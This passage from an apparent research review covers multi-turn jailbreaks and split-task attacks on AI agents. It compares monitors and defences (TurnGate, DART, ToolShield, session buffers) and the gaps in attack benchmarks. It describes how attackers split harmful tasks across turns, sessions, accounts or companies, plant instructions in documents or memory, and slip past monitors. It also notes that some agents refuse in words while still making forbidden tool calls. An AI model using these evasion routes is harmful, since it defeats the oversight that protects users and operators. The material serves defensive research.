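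*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with a trained model, TS-Guard. Before each tool call, TS-Guard receives the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call follows from planted instructions, and whether the call is safe. The agent receives this assessment and can choose a different action, so the user's legitimate task can continue despite an attack. In the researchers' tests, this reduced harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks under prompt injection by about 10 per cent.

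The training made TS-Guard much more selective than a general model. On 1,220 recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls. The published scores imply that it also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones, or 62 per cent. TS-Guard caught 315 unsafe calls and flagged 64 safe ones, or 7 per cent. These attacks also came from existing collections and did not adapt to the guard. They were mainly openly harmful requests and planted instructions, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that an attacker has carefully split into steps.

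### Monitors for whole conversations

A classifier that reads the whole exchange checks the model's draft reply before the user sees it. The classifier receives the earlier conversation, the new message and the draft, then either releases the draft or replaces it with a refusal. The draft matters because the same question can lead to a vague answer or to the one detail an attacker still needs.

Shen and colleagues compared several monitors on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They counted an attack as missed if the monitor blocked it too late or not at all.

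| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed (%) | Attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, whole exchange | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, whole exchange | 82.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 64.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with one label per conversation | 60.9 | 8.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 |

GPT-5.2 missed fewer attacks when it received less of the conversation, but only by blocking twice as many harmless users. TurnGate did better on both counts than either GPT-5.2 monitor, although it is built on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Its advantage comes from training that marks the turn at which a conversation becomes dangerous. Let S_t equal 1 if the conversation up to turn t, including the draft reply, contains enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block is:

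t* = min { t : S_t = 1 }

Blocking a conversation before t* interrupts it while it is still safe, but after t* the attacker already has the information. A harmless conversation has no t*, so any block is a mistake.

An attacking program produced examples by holding 8,000 conversations with harmful goals, and the researchers paired these with 8,000 harmless conversations that used similar technical language. TurnGate first learned from the labelled turns. It then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for releasing safe replies and blocking at t*, and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation. In the test, TurnGate blocked 41.4 per cent of attacks at the right turn and 40.9 per cent earlier.

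Those figures come from recorded conversations. In a live test, the attacker could change course whenever TurnGate blocked a reply. It succeeded on 26 per cent of the goals when allowed the fewest attempts, and on just under 68 per cent when allowed five times as many. Even the higher figure was well below the attacker's success rates against the rival monitors. But the test favoured TurnGate because the attacker was the same program that had produced the training conversations, and the attacker was not designed using knowledge of how TurnGate works. The improvement was smaller against a different attacking program. TurnGate also reduced attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other benchmarks, but not in the economic harm category or the malware and hacking category.

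Other monitors give each turn a risk score and combine the scores. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) points out that a simple average works poorly. Nine turns that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9 average 0.18, which is lower than a harmless conversation that scores 0.2 throughout. *THRD* (2026) combines the current turn's risk with the history and an assessment of the reply, and gives older evidence less weight. *Cognitive Firewall* keeps four checks separate, so any one can block a reply.

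Accumulating evidence across turns adds little when individual messages are already suspicious. *HRGuard* (2026), a defence against manipulation through relationships, can trigger on the score for one turn, on the cumulative score, or on a fixed rule. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, the full system triggered in 49.5 per cent of conversations and the fixed rules alone in 45.5 per cent. The results were almost the same whether the system used turn scores, cumulative scores or both, because most individual attack messages scored far above the threshold. The researchers estimated these figures from recorded conversations, so the attacker could not respond to the defence. A cumulative score should matter more for attacks like those in STAC, the benchmark of tool-call chains in which only the last call is harmful.

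Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots. Li and colleagues found in *SoK* that only a small and varied part of the research on multi-turn jailbreaks involves tools.

### Safety notes in the agent's context

An operator can give an agent advice instead of blocking it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that can send a chatbot written feedback before it replies, but by default sends nothing. Putting permanent instructions in the agent's context takes fewer resources.

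Li and colleagues tested several such instructions against STAC. One tells the agent to review the whole conversation before each tool call, list who could be affected, weigh the harms against the benefits, and refuse if the harms are greater. Another asks the agent to summarise what the user has been trying to achieve.

They also tested ToolShield, a defence released with the MT-AgentRisk benchmark. Before the agent is deployed, ToolShield tries out the tools, records what can go wrong, and uses this to write safety notes for each tool. The notes stay in the agent's context during every task. For the STAC test, the researchers adapted ToolShield to learn from earlier attacks in the same environments.

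The table shows attack success against GPT-4.1, in per cent, over the three live turns.

| Defence | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Summarising the user's aims | 79.3 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| Weighing harms and benefits | 58.6 | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| ToolShield | 68.5 | 75.6 | 78.1 |

Neither the harm-benefit instruction nor ToolShield is close to adequate. The harm-benefit instruction worked best on the first turn but lost most of its advantage once the attacker could respond to refusals, so a one-turn test would have wrongly ranked it first. ToolShield held up better over later turns, perhaps because its notes described specific dangers, though its access to earlier attacks in the same environments also gave it an advantage.

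The harm-benefit instruction was also weaker on other models. Attacks succeeded on the first turn 71.0 per cent of the time on Qwen3-32B, 70.6 per cent on Mistral-Small and 78.1 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B. Across these three models and four different instructions, between 74.3 and 92.5 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the third turn.

The attacker in these tests adapted to the agent's replies but did not know which defence was in use. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exact text of the agent's instructions and told it to get round them. The attacker's final success rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found that its attempts to deal with the instructions gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

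The drop shows that this attacker made poor use of what it knew about the defence, because a capable attacker can ignore information that does not help. A person or a trained program might use the information better, so operators cannot conclude from the drop that publishing their defences is safe.

### Changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues built DART to intervene only when an agent seems to be moving towards unsafe behaviour. It monitors the model's internal representations of the agent's context. Let h_i be the internal state before a new piece of context arrives, such as a user's message or a tool result, and h_(i+1) the state afterwards. DART measures how far the change points in a direction u that the researchers associate with unsafe behaviour, and adds up the results:

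r_i = (h_(i+1) - h_i) · u

A_t = r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_t = (h_(t+1) - h_0) · u

The states in between cancel, so A_t measures how far the model has moved along u since the start of the task. If A_t passes a threshold, DART finds the piece of context with the largest r_i. It then adds a reminder that identifies this piece and tells the agent not to carry out the step or the wider task. The agent has to reconsider before its next action.

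The researchers calculated u by subtracting the average change in harmless tasks from the average change in harmful ones. But harmless tasks also change the state, and over a long task these small changes can hide an attack, so the researchers removed from u the main patterns of change found in harmless tasks. On ASEval, a benchmark where signs of an attack are sparse, this correction raised the share of attacks detected from 7–40 per cent, depending on the model, to 60–85 per cent.

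On MT-AgentRisk, Wang and colleagues compared DART with ToolShield. The table gives averages for six open-weight models.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Harmless conversations without a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 |
| ToolShield | 55 | 91 |
| DART | 25 | 85 |

Both columns depend on whether the agent's final reply is a refusal, so they do not show how many harmful tasks (first column) or useful tasks (second column) the agent completed. An agent can refuse in words while still making the forbidden tool call, as Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*.

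DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so the 25 per cent that still succeeded did so because the agent ignored the reminder. The attack success rate fell to zero on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B but was still 53 per cent on Qwen3-32B. In a smaller test with a stricter threshold, DART stopped the agent instead of reminding it. No attack succeeded on any of the six models, and the agents refused no more harmless requests than before. At the normal threshold, stopping the agent would have interrupted much more legitimate work.

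In one set of prompt-injection tests, a reminder raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 33 to 87 per cent. DART had detected the attacks, but the small model misinterpreted the warning.

The direction u seems to reflect whether an outside instruction is present more than how harmful it is. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the monitor flagged 98 per cent of harmless instructions planted in a document, almost the same share as for harmful ones. It was much worse at detecting when the agent misused its tools without any planted instruction. On a benchmark of such cases, AUC was at most 0.71 even for the more capable models.

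DART learned from 30 harmful and 30 harmless trajectories in each benchmark and was then tested on 40 of each per model. The attacks in these comparisons were fixed, so the attacker did not know of DART or adapt to it. Its strong result is therefore not directly comparable to ToolShield's result on STAC, where the attacker responded to every refusal.

ReDiR, a system by Dai and colleagues, uses a small encoder to compress the whole trajectory into a few internal signals, which it feeds into the model before each action to influence what the model does. During training, the model receives a harmful task stated openly and produces a safe response. The encoder then learns to make the model respond the same way when the task arrives in parts. Attack success fell below 8 per cent on MT-AgentRisk and AgentDojo, compared with about 20 to 34 per cent for the strongest rival defence. The researchers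 assume an attacker who knows the agent's tools but cannot alter the defence. The benchmarks predate ReDiR, so their attacks were not designed to evade it.

Both methods require access to the model's internal states. A shop that uses another company's closed model would need that company's help to install either one.

### All of one user's sessions

When an attacker starts a new session for each part of a task, a defence has to connect the sessions. Brown and colleagues built a buffer that does this in four steps:

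1. A filter scores each of the user's requests for harmfulness.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. With each new request, a second model reads the stored requests together and looks for a pattern of misuse.
4. If it finds one, the system refuses that user's later requests.

The test used simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 for separate requests to 0.86 for the buffer. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the quality of the second model matters.

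The researchers also designed an attacker who anticipated the defence. A simpler version of the defence, which kept only the most recent requests, failed against this attacker. The buffer of suspicious requests did better, but the attacker still caused many more false alarms. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90 per cent of the harmful users, only 13 to 19 per cent of the buffer's flags were correct.

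The harmless users in the test were unusually hard to tell from attackers because their requests were parts of questions about hazardous biology. Ordinary customers would probably cause fewer false alarms, but attackers would also be rarer among them, which would lower the share of flags that are correct. A flag of this quality justifies a closer look at an account, but not automatic closure. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a monitor updates its estimate as linked turns arrive and triggers a review once the evidence passes a threshold.

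### Several accounts or companies

The buffer fails if the attacker uses a different account for each part. Brown and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, since each account may need its own payment method and frequent switching can look suspicious. They also cite Anthropic's response to the 2025 espionage campaign as evidence that banning linked accounts is practical. These arguments are reasonable, but their experiments assume that each user has one stable account.

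A company can search for patterns across its users. Brown and colleagues mention Clio, a system that groups millions of conversation snippets to find coordinated abuse, but note that its developers published no figures on how well it works. An attacker who sends the parts to different companies is even harder to detect, though in principle the companies could do so by comparing records. Such a defence has no measured success rate to compare with those for TurnGate or DART.

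### What monitoring costs

False alarms are a particular problem for people whose honest work resembles an attack. TurnGate blocked 7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity conversations after training on that subject, and 14 per cent after training only on chemistry. Suppose a security company's staff hold 1,000 harmless conversations in a week while attackers hold 10. At the lower rate, TurnGate would block about 8 attacks and 71 harmless conversations, so about nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. The harmless conversations in the test were deliberately similar to attacks, but much of security staff's daily work also resembles attacks.

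False alarms can prevent agents from doing a lot of useful work. DART raised false alarms in 28 per cent of harmless MT-AgentRisk conversations on Mistral-Small-24B, and the share of harmless conversations without a refusal fell from 97.5 to 75 per cent. An operator can raise the detection threshold to reduce false alarms, but some attacks may then go undetected.

The delay that a defence adds varies greatly between designs. DART adds between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds to each step because it reuses calculations that the agent has already made. Wang and colleagues also built a rough version of a defence that simulates the agent's possible next actions. It added about 6.7 seconds per step, while the agent itself, running on Qwen3-8B, needed 3.9 seconds. TurnGate's small model is fast, but the system has to hold back each reply until the draft is complete, so users cannot read the answer as it is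 being written. ReDiR sometimes saved time by ending harmful tasks early.

These measurements do not account for the privacy users lose when sessions are linked. Brown and colleagues call their buffer inexpensive because it stores few requests and needs one extra model call, but they do not count privacy either. The buffer is designed to keep the requests that look most suspicious, which for an innocent person might be a question about an overdose or research for a crime novel. A company that promises to retain no data could not use it. Brown and colleagues also suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make new accounts harder to open. These checks would apply to every user, including people with good reason to ask a medical or legal question anonymously.

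## Untested attacks and defences built for the wrong threats

A defence's measured success rate covers only the attacks researchers thought of and had the resources to run. Tests of multi-turn attacks can miss much more than tests of single-message attacks. A defence can therefore do well in tests and still do little against the attacks agents actually face.

### Why multi-turn attacks are hard to chart

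Suppose an attacker can choose among ten kinds of move at each turn, such as asking for a little more, claiming a new role or changing the subject. A single-turn test has ten possibilities to cover, but over five turns there are 100,000 (10^5) possible sequences. If the attacker can also start a fresh session between any two turns, each of the four gaps doubles the total, bringing it to 1.6 million.

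Many of these sequences would be pointless or nearly identical, so the figures overstate the work. In replay experiments by Wei and colleagues, about half the messages in a successful attack were enough to repeat its result. If that held in general, testers could replace the 100,000 five-turn sequences with the 1,100 sequences of two or three moves. But a tester who hasn't held the longer conversation may not know what to write in the shorter one.

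Each attempt to attack an agent is also slow. DecompBench, the benchmark of split tasks in a simulated workplace, takes about 15 hours per agent when the tasks arrive whole and 36 hours when they arrive in parts. Every task needs a fresh copy of the workplace, including a database and a code repository, and two tasks running on one machine would interfere with each other, so Kothamasu and colleagues ran the tasks one after another. After three runs of the smaller models gave similar results, they tested the larger models only once to save money.

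The 253 split tasks took 36 hours, or about eight and a half minutes each. At that rate, 100,000 sequences would take one machine more than a year and a half. Using more machines would shorten that time but would not lower the total cost.

Researchers can save effort by writing attacks in advance and sending the same ones to every model. Most safety benchmarks work this way, as Jain and colleagues point out. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but a script cannot respond to the model's replies. If the furniture shop's assistant refuses to refund $105, a script that thanks it for the $105 and asks for $120 no longer makes sense. The attack will probably fail, and the tester may mistake a broken script for a resistant assistant. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a study of how well models follow instructions in long conversations, makes the same criticism and adds that developers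 can end up tuning their models to a fixed set of questions.

Records of real attacks could fill some of the gaps, but AI companies hold most of the logs and publish only selected cases. Many benchmark developers also keep their attacks private. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs widely used AI benchmarks, withholds the attacks in its jailbreak test to avoid helping attackers or compromising the test. Kothamasu and colleagues restrict access to DecompBench. Outsiders therefore cannot check how closely private tests resemble the attacks in companies' logs.

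### How single-turn tests became the standard

Conley and Chang describe HarmBench as perhaps the most widely adopted framework for testing models against attacks. Its developers tested 33 models on 510 harmful behaviours, using only single-turn attacks. AILuminate, from MLCommons, has more than 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, and each test is also one message and one reply. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present it as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for AI product risk and reliability. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, its tests have covered 109 models, and the working group behind them includes people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

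Single-message tests work well as a standard because they take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and the judge has only one reply to read per message. A company choosing between two suppliers can compare their scores without having to consider how an attacking program behaved on each model.

Many multi-turn studies also borrow their goals from the single-turn collections. Li and colleagues took the goals for their experiments in *SoK* from HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. These goals fit into one message, and most are requests for text. Few depend on an agent's tools, stored data or memory, so studies that borrow them test longer conversations but few new kinds of harm.

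MLCommons has a separate test for jailbreaks, which measures a "resilience gap". A model that gives safe replies to 80 per cent of ordinary prompts and 60 per cent of prompts with a jailbreak has a gap of 20 percentage points. In version 0.5, MLCommons tested 39 text models with role-play, misdirection, encoded text and changes of language, and 35 of them received lower grades than in the ordinary safety test. This version covers only single-turn interactions, which MLCommons lists as one of its weaknesses. For version 1.0, due in early 2026, MLCommons planned newer attacks, more languages and a more accurate judge, but did not mention multi-turn conversations. It is also developing a standard for agents.

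Progress on static tests may also be less than it seems. Conley and Chang cite an analysis in which scores on static attack tests were strongly correlated with models' general abilities, while resistance to adaptive attacks was much more weakly correlated with them. A model can therefore improve on a static test because it has become more capable overall, without becoming much harder to manipulate.

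Official guidance does little to correct the emphasis on single messages, at least as Conley and Chang describe it:

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications | The most serious risks, including prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information | It is a list of risks, not a test |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems | How to measure a model's resistance |
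| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | A call for adversarial testing | Whether tests should have one turn or several |
| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Robustness and cybersecurity tests for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Whether tests should have one turn or several |

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. MITRE also maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, which Anthropic used to classify misuse. If this description is right, a company could meet the demand for adversarial testing by using only single messages. Cisco has an interest in finding a gap, since it sells security products and recommends its own taxonomy as part of the remedy. But the gap is plausible, because laws and general frameworks seldom specify test procedures in such detail.

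Conley and Chang suggest that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. In Cisco's comparison, this rule would flag eight of the 15 models. Three of the eight are Amazon's Nova models, which resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn attacks. The rule is a reasonable way to find results that need explaining, but it doesn't identify the most dangerous models.

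### Where the studies fall on the attack surface

The table places the main attack studies on the four dimensions of the attack surface, according to their principal experiments.

| Study | Channel | Span | Attacker | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, X-Teaming | User | One session | Responsive | Text |
| SEMA, *MultiBreak* | User | One session | Planned | Text |
| TACT-Bench, STING | User | One session | Responsive | Action |
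| STAC | User | One session | Planned, then responsive | Action |
| MT-AgentRisk | User | One session | Planned | Action |
| DecompBench | User | Several sessions | Planned | Action |
| Jones and colleagues | User | Several models | Planned | Text |
| Jain and colleagues | User or document | Several sessions | Responsive | Disclosure or decision |
| Slingshot | Another agent | One session | Responsive | Action |
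| AgentLAB | User, document or memory | One long task | Mostly responsive | Action |
| *Hidden in Memory*, *MemoryDojo* | Document, then memory | Several sessions | Planned | Action |

In the first five rows, a user talks to a model in one session. *SoK* reports the same concentration in a larger sample. Of the 45 multi-turn methods that Li and colleagues classified, 34 follow a single conversation, eight explore several branches and three split the goal across isolated sessions. Their experiments cover only single conversations because they found no branching or session-splitting program that let them change one part at a time. Their count excludes studies of prompt injection and memory unless the study measured a jailbreak, so it understates the research on agents.

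Several combinations have little or no coverage in the table:

- **A responsive attacker who uses several accounts or companies.** DecompBench fixes every part in advance, and Jones and colleagues used two models in a set order. Nobody in the table tested an attacker who takes a refusal from one company's model and rewords the request for another's.
- **A disclosure assembled from several sessions.** A user could ask the payroll assistant for one average on Monday and the other on Thursday. Jain and colleagues did test whether an agent would reveal a password, but a single reply was enough to give it away.
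- **Another agent that returns repeatedly.** A delivery company's agent could ask the furniture shop's assistant for one harmless detail about a customer each day.
- **An attacker who corrects a planted memory.** In the memory studies, the attacker improved the text beforehand but did not observe a later session and try again.

Each of the 72 combinations also includes only one of the four channels, although an attacker could use two at once. A customer might send the shop an invoice with planted text and then refer to it in the chat. The four channels form six pairs, which add 108 combinations across the three spans, two kinds of attacker and three goals.

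Untested combinations aren't necessarily dangerous, and some would be hard to carry out. Attackers who move between accounts or companies deserve attention first, because investigators have already caught people doing this.

### MultiBreak

The largest attempt to widen coverage is *MultiBreak*, with 10,389 conversations and 2,665 distinct harmful goals. The collection that human red-teamers produced in 2024 has 537 conversations and 406 distinct goals. RedQueen has 56,000 conversations, but they come from 40 templates and cover only 656 distinct goals.

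The *MultiBreak* team took harmful goals from 14 existing collections and trained three language models to turn each goal into a conversation of two to six turns. The team limited the length to control the cost, then tried each conversation on four open-weight models and kept it if it succeeded in at least 75 per cent of model-judge pairs. Another model rewrote the borderline conversations, and the team discarded the rest. The successful conversations became training material for the next round.

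To measure variety, the team sorted the conversations into 26 categories of harm and calculated a score from the share p_i in each:

D = -(p_1 log p_1 + ... + p_26 log p_26) / log 26

The score, D, is 0 if every conversation is in the same category and 1 if the categories are equally full. *MultiBreak* scores 0.94, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for four earlier collections, which is real progress in the range of subjects. But D measures only subjects, so a collection could score 1 even if all its conversations belonged to a single combination in the table. All the conversations in *MultiBreak* belong to one combination, since each comes from a user, in one session, with a plan fixed in advance and a text as the goal.

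The collection's headline result also depends heavily on the judge. *MultiBreak* reports a success rate up to 54.0 percentage points above that of the next best collection, a lead measured on a small DeepSeek model with Llama Guard as the judge (83.3 per cent against 29.3). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the lead was 3.1 points (26.6 per cent against 23.5).

Neither judge was reliable on that model. In a sample labelled by people, Llama Guard flagged 60 per cent of the harmless replies as harmful, and the GPT judge agreed with those labels only 13.4 per cent of the time. Both types of judge had also helped select the conversations. With two newer judges, an older collection had the highest success rate on Llama 3.1 8B.

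The judges disagreed at least as much on GPT-5, a stronger model. Attacks from CoSafe, an older collection, succeeded in 0.6 per cent of attempts according to Llama Guard and 51.9 per cent according to GPT-4o-mini. The team also used its method to produce 880 new conversations, which succeeded against GPT-5 in 32.4 and 54.9 per cent of attempts respectively. A large collection reduces random error but can't correct for a judge that is consistently wrong.

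*MultiBreak* is still useful for finding the subjects that a defence neglects. It tested two defences designed for multi-turn attacks, X-Boundary and NBF-LLM, which lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1 per cent to 18.1 and 24.0 per cent respectively. Both worked well on computer intrusion, fraud and weapons, but less well on medical, legal and financial advice, a difference that an average success rate would have hidden. Because the attacks were fixed, these results do not show how either defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

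Longer conversations were not always more effective. The team wrote conversations for 50 new goals and tried them on three small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 8.0 per cent for single messages to 20.8 per cent for two to six turns, then fell to 14.8 per cent for seven to ten. The generators were trained mainly on the shorter conversations, so the fall may reflect their training rather than a general limit.

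### What zero successes can rule out

Even when researchers have tested a combination, they have often made only five attempts. Cisco did this for most topics, and Jain and colleagues did it for most pairings in each scenario.

Suppose that all five attempts fail. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is (1 - p)^5. The highest rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one at which five failures would have a 5 per cent chance:

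(1 - p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

Five failures in five attempts are therefore compatible with an attack that works up to 45 per cent of the time. If there are still no successes, this upper limit falls to 26 per cent after ten failures, 9.5 per cent after 30, 5 per cent after 59 and 1 per cent after 299.

This matters most when a report divides its results into many cells with few attempts in each. If 100 combinations of model and topic each had a true attack success rate of 20 per cent, five attempts at each would produce no successes in about 33 of them (0.8^5 = 0.33). A reader might think the models resist the attack in those 33 combinations, although all 100 are equally vulnerable.

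Testing each of the 72 combinations 59 times would take 4,248 attempts. At the pace of DecompBench's split tasks, one agent would need about 25 days of running time, which is long but feasible. The result would still apply only to the attackers in the test. Fifty-nine failures by a clumsy attacker are weak evidence that a skilled one would also fail, and attempts that share wording or a conversation provide less evidence than independent attempts.

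### Defending against the wrong mix of attacks

An example with invented numbers shows how a test can favour the wrong defence. Defence A blocks 95 per cent of encoded prompts, which are harmful requests disguised with a cipher or unusual spelling, but only 20 per cent of split tasks. Defence B blocks 60 per cent of encoded prompts and 70 per cent of split tasks. If s is the share of attacks that are split tasks, then:

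share blocked = (1 - s) × rate for encoded prompts + s × rate for split tasks

| | Encoded prompts blocked (%) | Split tasks blocked (%) | Test mix, 90:10 (%) | Field mix, 20:80 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 95 | 20 | 87.5 | 35 |
| Defence B | 60 | 70 | 61 | 68 |

A developer whose test contains 90 encoded prompts for every 10 split tasks would choose A. If real attackers send 20 encoded prompts for every 80 split tasks, A blocks only about half as many attacks as B. The wrong mix of attacks in the test led to the bad choice, since neither defence changed and no judge made a mistake.

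The two defences block equal shares when s is 35/85, or about 41 per cent. A developer choosing between them therefore only needs to know whether split tasks make up more or less than about 41 per cent of the real mix.

A developer could often use both defences. If they fail independently, together they would block 98 per cent of encoded prompts and 76 per cent of split tasks, or about 80 per cent of the field mix. But using both would also combine their false alarms and delays, so the developer would still have to decide how strict to make each one.

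The real-world equivalent of choosing A is to keep training models to refuse single messages. DecompBench shows the danger, because most of the agents it tested refused nearly all the tasks when given them whole but few when the tasks were split. The Talos logs contained divided work and false claims of ownership, but no sophisticated encoding. Still, some of the attackers in Anthropic's records made openly malicious requests, and an outsider who plants text in a document may get only one message to the agent. Amy Chang therefore goes too far when she says, in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use".

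Developers can make the opposite mistake by concentrating on long conversations. If an attacker puts each part of a task in a fresh session, no single session contains enough for a monitor such as TurnGate to block it, so every part gets through even though the monitor is working as designed. If an attacker instead succeeds with a single false claim of ownership, a monitor that relies on a pattern across turns will add cost and delay without catching them.

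There seem to be no public figures on how developers divide their efforts between these defences, so misallocation is a plausible but unconfirmed risk.

### Replies to the misallocation argument

One reply is that easy attacks deserve attention first, because more people can carry them out. Anyone can copy an encoded prompt from a forum, but splitting a task takes planning. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, applies this reasoning in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

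The reply is sound but incomplete, because the harm done by each successful attack matters as well as the number of attackers. Suppose that 1,000 people try an encoded prompt and 20 try a split task. Defence A lets through 50 encoded prompts and 16 split tasks, while Defence B lets through 400 and 6. A is clearly better by number of attacks, letting through 66 to B's 406. But if a successful encoded prompt does one unit of harm and a successful split task does 100, A allows 1,650 units of harm and B allows 1,000.

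Splitting tasks is also becoming easier. A language model wrote all the parts in DecompBench, and criminals already have a toolkit that divides an intrusion between agents.

Another fair objection is that nobody knows how common each kind of attack is in the field, because the logs are biased. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts of each kind against Defence A, and five encoded prompts and 80 split tasks succeed. An investigator who finds only the successes would conclude that 94 per cent of attacks are split tasks, although the true share is half. Encoded prompts may be rare in the logs because models have learned to refuse them, and a developer who dropped that protection might see them return. The logs can also undercount split tasks, because careful attackers who spread a task over several accounts seldom appear in them.

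Some single-turn hardening may still carry over to conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risks facing young people in China, compared models' average scores on single messages and on conversations. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical order. Some models still moved several places, including one that rose from sixth to first and another that fell from third to eighth. The correlation is only 0.40 for the nine Cisco models listed earlier, although it would probably be higher with the other Claude models, which did well in both tests.

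A correlation like this does not show that the single-turn training caused the multi-turn resistance, because a careful developer may work on both. Experiments that add one defence to one model are better evidence, but their results are less encouraging. Circuit breakers, for example, stopped nearly all unfamiliar single-turn attacks but lowered Crescendo's success rate by only 10 percentage points.

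In replay experiments by Wei and colleagues, the final message alone was often enough to reproduce a two-turn attack, so a model trained to refuse that message would presumably stop the longer attack too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a harmful task split across several messages, because each message may be unobjectionable on its own.

Refusal rates on whole and split tasks can also be highly correlated even when agents refuse few split tasks. In DecompBench, the seven agents rank in almost the same order on both rates, with a correlation of 0.93, but the agent that refused the most split tasks refused only one in six.
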